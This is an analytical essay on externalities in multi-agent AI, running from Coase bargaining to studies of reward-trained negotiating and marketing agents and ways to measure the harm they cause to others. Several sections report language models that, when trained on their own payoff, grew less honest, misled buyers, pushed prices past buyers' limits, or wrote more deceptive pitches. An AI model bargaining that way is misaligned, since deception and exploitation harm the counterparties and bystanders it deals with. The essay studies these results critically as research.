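Ronald Coase argued that people affected by an externality can often resolve it themselves. In the pollution example, the downstream firm could pay the upstream firm to make 6 units instead of 10. The upstream firm would lose 8 in profit and the downstream firm would save 16, so any payment between 8 and 16 leaves both better off. If the downstream firm instead had a legal right to clean water, the upstream firm would have to pay it at least 24 in compensation but would still choose to make 6 units.

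This argument usually assumes that both sides know all the gains and losses. Scheid and colleagues ask whether it still works when the two sides have to learn these by trial and error. In their model, two players choose repeatedly from a fixed set of actions, and the upstream player's choice affects both payoffs. Each player uses a learning method whose average payoff approaches the best that player could have achieved.

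Without payments, the upstream player learns to do what is best for itself. If that isn't best for the pair, the two players keep losing value at a steady rate, however well they both learn. In the pollution example, they would lose 8 each period.

With payments, the downstream player first finds the smallest sum that will persuade the upstream player to take each action. It makes the same offer for many rounds, sees how often the upstream player accepts, and then adjusts the offer. If the right sum is 8 and the downstream player starts by assuming it is between 0 and 20, it might offer 10 and succeed, 5 and fail, 7.50 and fail, then 8.75 and succeed, getting gradually closer to 8. Once it knows the price of each action, it learns which one is worth paying for. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss to the pair then shrinks towards zero.

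The proof depends on the upstream player taking whatever deal pays best at the time. A more strategic player could turn down offers of 10 for a while to make the downstream player offer more. It could also threaten to pollute more than it otherwise would, much as the seller of the operating licence collected money for not selling.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the result to situations that change over time, such as pollution that builds up. The harmed party again learns what payments it needs to make, now for each state of the environment, and then uses them to steer the other player. The average welfare loss again goes to zero, provided the players visit every state often enough.

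In Helou's simulation, which is simpler than the theory, an agent travels towards a goal and can take a fast, polluting route or a costly detour that reduces pollution. The agent nearly always chose the fast route without payments. A fixed subsidy led it to take the detour more often, and pollution fell and total welfare rose. Helou set the subsidy in advance to cover the detour's cost to the agent, so the simulation shows that a well-chosen payment works but doesn't test whether the players could have learned what payment to set.

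In both papers, the harmed party is one of the two bargainers. The generator's neighbour could join the bargaining too. If the noise would cost him 8, he could pay the seller and the buyer a total of between 6 and 8 to call off the rental. But the 100 customers who each lose 10 when they all sign with a monopolist would have to find one another and agree on who pays. Even a few well-organised parties can fail to reach a deal. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Denmark, where waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less. Bargaining didn't produce the efficient result, which the study attributed to the cost of making deals, strategic behaviour and each side knowing things the other didn't.

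## How the agent's gain relates to others' losses

When an agent changes its conduct, the total change in everyone's payoffs is the agent's own gain plus whatever happens to the others. Write $g$ for the agent's gain compared with a baseline, $T$ for the change in the total and $L$ for the combined loss of everyone except the agent. Then

$$L = g - T.$$

If the total stays the same, the others lose exactly what the agent gains, and the gain is a transfer. If the total falls, they lose more than the agent gains, because the agent has destroyed value as well as taking it. If the total rises by more than the agent gains, the others share in the gain. (A smaller rise leaves them worse off, but by less than the agent gains.) The generator and the prisoner's dilemma provide examples:

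| Change | Agent gains | Others lose | Total changes by | Others' loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller raises the price from 7 to 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Player defects on a cooperator instead of cooperating | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Sale at 9 instead of no sale, neighbour loses 3 | 5 | 2 | +3 | 0.4 |
| Sale at 7 instead of no sale, no neighbour | 3 | −3 (a gain) | +6 | −1 |

### Loss per unit gained

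The last column is $L/g$. In CEO Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol's rivals lost about $1.68 for every dollar that Sol earned beyond what the fixed policy earned in its seat. The eight companies together were therefore about 68 cents worse off for each extra dollar Sol earned, though some of that money may have gone to customers, whom the scores don't include.

This ratio also determines how large a penalty must be. If a developer rewards an agent with $g - \lambda L$, the agent still benefits from a gain when $L/g$ is below $1/\lambda$. At a ratio of 1.68, a weight $\lambda$ of about 0.6 removes the incentive. A weight of 1 works like a difference reward, so the agent benefits only from gains that raise the total payoff.

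The ratio fails when the agent itself loses money. These four results from Yan and colleagues show how:

| Model | Its own company | Its rivals | Rivals' loss per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | gains | lose | 1.68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | loses | gain | 2.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | gains | gain | −3.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | loses | lose | −9.43 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's rivals lost the most, but the last column ranks it best of the four for its effect on others. The same column ranks Gemini worse than Sol, even though Gemini's rivals gained.

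The ratio of others' losses to the agent's gain can also be misleadingly high when the gain is small. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rivals lost less than half as much as Sol's, but its ratio is 7.18 because it earned only slightly more than the fixed policy. Averaging ratios across games makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent gains 1 in one game and 199 in another, while the others lose 50 in each. The total loss divided by the total gain is 0.5, but the average of the two games' ratios is about 25. Dividing totals is safer, but the result can still be unstable. Sol's ratio of 1.68 comes from averages over three seeds. The total for all eight companies rose with one seed and fell with the other two, so the ratio was below 1 for the first seed and above 1 for the other two.

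### Training a seller for its own profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B only on its own payoff as it haggled with an untrained copy of itself. Each player has a limit, the price at which it could trade on the open market instead. In each round, both players name a price and write a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so any price between the limits benefits both.

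The trained seller's reward was its share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, or zero without a deal. The seller had access to the buyer's limit, while the buyer had only a range for the seller's. The researchers trained sellers with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and a variant called CISPO. They then compared trained and untrained sellers with identical items and limits, in about 320 pairs of games for each condition. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the conversations for honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4.

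The table shows how the trained sellers' results differ from the untrained seller's. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the gap between the limits.

| Method | Price when a deal closed | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Deal rate | Seller's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.35 | −0.51 | +0.31 | −0.13 | −0.44 |
| CISPO | +0.47 | −0.66 | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.72 |

With CISPO, the average price was 1.025 on a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's. Buyers who made a deal therefore paid slightly more, on average, than the item would have cost them elsewhere. The rules allowed them to bid above their limit.

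The sellers did this mainly through the prices they asked. In one game between two players trained together, the seller wrote that it wanted "a mutually agreeable deal" and asked $7.00 for a bag of salt. The buyer paid $6.50, although salt was available elsewhere for $6.17. An untrained seller used nearly the same words but asked $5.50.

The published figures for CISPO are inconsistent, so they don't support the ratio of 3.6 obtained by dividing the buyer's loss by the seller's gain. Each deal gives the pair a combined payoff of 1 at any price, so their total payoff should fall by the same amount as the deal rate, 0.28. The reported changes add up to a fall of 0.48, perhaps because they come from different sets of games. The ratio is 1.7 if the buyer's figure is right, which means the seller gained 0.38, or 2.5 if the seller's figure is right, which means the buyer lost 0.46. In both cases,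 the buyer lost more than the seller gained because the seller's high prices prevented some deals.

In situations it had not trained for, the same seller's payoff rose by 0.30 when both sides knew both limits but fell by 0.28 when neither side knew the other's limit. In the latter case, the buyer's payoff also fell by 0.51 and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.85. Training a single model to play both roles did not lead to even splits either. In one condition, the seller gained 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22.

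The victim in all these games is the buyer, the agent's counterparty. No third party has a payoff, so the experiment provides evidence about exploitation of the counterparty but not about how payoff training affects bystanders.

The honesty score is also a poor measure of the buyer's loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Players who knew both limits usually misled the other side but still got less than half of the surplus. The models' average honesty ranged from 1.11 to about 1.36, but their average payoffs were within 0.01 of each other.

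### When the harm is a rate of deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured harm only by what the agents wrote. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to turn Amazon descriptions of electronics into sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who compared two pitches for the same product and picked one. One training method had the models imitate the winning pitches. The other, called text feedback, also had them predict the customers' comments.

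The paper summarizes its result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained Llama model's pitches won 56.3 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's, where equal pitches would win 50 percent. For the deception figure, GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether each pitch would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice, a question based on American consumer law. The share of flagged pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in every thousand.

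The 6.3-point gain and the 14.0 percent rise in the flagged share come from different training methods. The first method raised the flagged share by 5.7 percent, and the second gained 5.9 points. The 14.0 percent rise is also fragile, because El and Zou ran the check three times and in two of them the flagged share was 2.54 percent both before and after training. The evidence is better for a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts. With that audience, text feedback raised Llama's flagged share from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and all three checks after training gave higher figures than any of the three before it.

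Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen's flagged share rose by 57 percent with one method, but its sales hardly changed. In a separate task, Llama learned to write social media posts that won more likes, while the share of posts containing made-up numbers fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

Calculating buyers' losses from a rate of deception requires knowing how many purchases the false claims changed and how much each of those buyers lost. Suppose three extra pitches in a thousand are deceptive and each leads to one bad purchase. If the pitches wrongly describe a phone case as silicone, the three buyers might lose $2 each. If they overstate what a $900 camera can do, the loss could be hundreds of times larger at the same rate of deception.

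The experiment can't provide these numbers because customers had to choose between two pitches for the same product, so a false claim could not lead anyone to buy the wrong thing or something unnecessary. The game also has no prices or product values. It does show that the pitches became more persuasive, including to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A real increase in sales could also harm a third party. If the customer would otherwise have bought from a competitor, that competitor loses the sale even if the pitch is entirely true, so a measure of deception would not count the loss.

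### A model that nobody uses

An AI model can shift payoffs without making a move. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the Poisoned Apple effect. In their setup, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the two sides may exchange messages, to make the result as fair as possible.

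In one example, four models are available at first. Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and fairness is 1.00 on a scale where 1 is an even split. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator avoids this by switching to other rules, which give a fairness of 0.990. Under those rules neither player wants to use the new model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice has gained 0.03 and Bob has lost 0.04, a loss of about 1.3 for each unit Alice gained.

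This loss appears only when comparing the whole market before and after the release. Replacing agents one at a time, as in CEO Arena, or calculating a penalty from rollouts would miss it, because the new model never plays in the game. Bob is Alice's counterparty in the bargaining but a third party to the release, which he had no say in.

To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took average payoffs from about 80,000 simulated games between 13 models. They calculated the equilibrium for every possible set of available models, then added one model at a time. Many of these additions helped one player and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

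The effect was more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that cared about fairness, the effect's share of the opposing shifts rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent. After a release, the regulator might do best to ban a different model and also change the rules, which gives a release more ways to shift payoffs.

These results show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed game, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur in practice. The regulator in the model knows every payoff and rewrites the rules to reverse a 0.014 drop in fairness, which a real regulator would probably tolerate. The "releases" are also additions to a list of existing models, not decisions by anyone trying to influence a regulator.

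### When others gain too

An agent that pursues only its own profit can also raise the parties' combined gain. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller that negotiates with three buyers in separate conversations. Each buyer has a hidden budget, and the seller can't send enough messages to bargain fully with all three. Its reward is its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost.

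In the last part of training, the share of sales that went to the buyer with the highest budget rose from about 56 to 97 percent. Allocative inefficiency therefore fell, although it was not part of the reward. Over all of training, the seller's share of the available profit on completed sales also rose, from about 7 to 68 percent.

One test product, which costs the seller $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99, shows how these changes affect buyers. The top buyer can pay up to $38.37, the middle buyer can pay up to $25.83, and the third buyer's budget is below the seller's cost. The seller's early share of the profit corresponds to a price of about $20, and its late share corresponds to about $30.

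| Sale | Seller | Top buyer | Middle buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle buyer pays $20 | 1.25 | 0 | 5.83 | 7.08 |
| Top buyer pays $20 | 1.25 | 18.37 | 0 | 19.62 |
| Top buyer pays $30 | 11.25 | 8.37 | 0 | 19.62 |

If training moves the sale from the middle buyer at $20 to the top buyer at $30, the seller gains $10 and the buyers together gain $2.54, although the middle buyer loses $5.83. If the top buyer would have got the item anyway, the $10 is simply a transfer from that buyer to the seller. With 56 percent of sales going to the top buyer before training and all of them afterwards, the buyers would lose about $4.50 per sale on average, while the combined gains of the buyers and seller would rise by about $5.50. The trained seller also closed more deals, which helps buyers, so their losses could be smaller than this or even become gains.

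Other apparent examples of shared gains are harder to interpret. Players who dealt with AI delegates in the chip game seemed to benefit, but this may reflect which players chose not to use a delegate. In SEPO's auction, Arumugam and colleagues report that Gemma's payoff rose while its externality cost fell. But that cost measures joint waste, including the agent's own losses, so we can't tell from it whether others gained too.

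### Which games lead to which result

Game theory offers a way to separate shared interests from opposed ones. As *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) explains, any game between two players is the sum of a game in which they always get the same payoff and a game in which one wins what the other loses. If the payoffs are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the two parts are

$$c = \frac{u_A + u_B}{2}, \qquad z = \frac{u_A - u_B}{2},$$

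so that $u_A = c + z$ and $u_B = c - z$. Both players gain from a change if it raises $c$ by more than it moves $z$ in either direction.

In the generator sale, the price affects only $z$, so a better price for one side always comes at the other's expense. Closing a deal that would otherwise have failed raises $c$. When a player defects on a cooperator, the defector gains 2 and the partner loses 3, so $c$ falls from 3 to 2.5 and $z$ rises from 0 to 2.5.

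An agent trained on its own payoff will raise $c$ only if it can profit from doing so in the game. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained agent took more than twice as much surplus in one-on-one bargaining as leading general-purpose models did. If the surplus from a deal is fixed, such a gain must come from the other side, except where the agent closes deals that those models would have failed to close.

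Contracts with several terms leave more room for shared gains. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) also train only on their own payoff, but they negotiate over seven to ten terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms but care about others to different degrees, so both can gain if each gives way on what matters more to the other, as with the books and hats. For this reason, Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding terms such as delivery and warranties to their own training.

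It also matters whether the other side can be pushed into a loss. In the market with three buyers, the software rejects any bid above a buyer's budget, so no buyer can be worse off than with no deal. The buyers are also models trained to bargain. The haggling game in *Used Car Salesbots?* has neither protection, and the profit-seeking seller learned to push prices past the buyer's limit. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't show how much each protection helps the buyer.

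Unlike the players, bystanders make no moves, so the agent's effect on them can't depend on their own choices. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) splits every game into four parts, one of which, the non-strategic part, covers effects of this kind on a player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over the partner's two choices, the partner gets 3.5 points more when the agent cooperates than when it defects. Raising that 3.5 to 35 would make defection ten times as harmful, but each player would still earn more in a single round by defecting.

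In a repeated game, a partner playing a strategy such as grim trigger can retaliate, so the agent's payoff depends on how it treats the partner. The generator's neighbour has no way to retaliate, and his whole payoff is non-strategic. An agent trained on its own profit therefore has no reason to reduce the noise unless the neighbour can complain, sue or pay for quiet.

### Why one score is not enough

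A score of the form $g - \lambda L$ combines the agent's gain $g$ and the others' loss $L$ using a weight $\lambda$, and readers can't recover the gain and loss from the score alone. Suppose one agent gains 5 and causes others to lose 2, while another gains 3 and causes no loss. Both score 3 at a weight of 1, but the first scores higher at a weight of 0.5 and the second scores higher at a weight of 2. Readers who disagree with the weight need the separate figures to correct the score.

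Adding more terms to a score makes it easier for an improvement in one to hide a decline in another. In SEPO's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's externality cost rose, but its safety score still improved from −13.11 to −1.85, mainly because hostile opponents could no longer take as much from the model.

A plot can show the agent's gain on the horizontal axis and the others' change on the vertical axis. If the agent gains exactly what the others lose, the outcome lies on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees through the origin. Outcomes above the line raise the combined total, and outcomes below it lower the total. Astra is at the top right, where the agent and the others both gain. Sol is at the bottom right, where the agent gains and the others lose. DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the bottom left, where both lose, and Gemini is at the top left, where the agent loses and the others gain.

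The plot also shows why the ratio of others' loss to the agent's gain fails. This ratio depends only on the slope of the line from the origin to a point, so points on opposite sides of the origin can have the same ratio. The ratio is −3 both when the agent gains 2 and others gain 6, and when the agent loses 2 and others lose 6.

Yan and colleagues publish a similar plot, with the change in the whole market on the vertical axis. Bars around each point show the range across seeds, which a single score would also hide. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot the change in the trained agent's payoff against the change in its honesty. Sellers trained alone gained money and became less honest, while models trained to play both roles did worse on both measures. Unlike a weighted score, this plot also needs no exchange rate between points of honesty and dollars.
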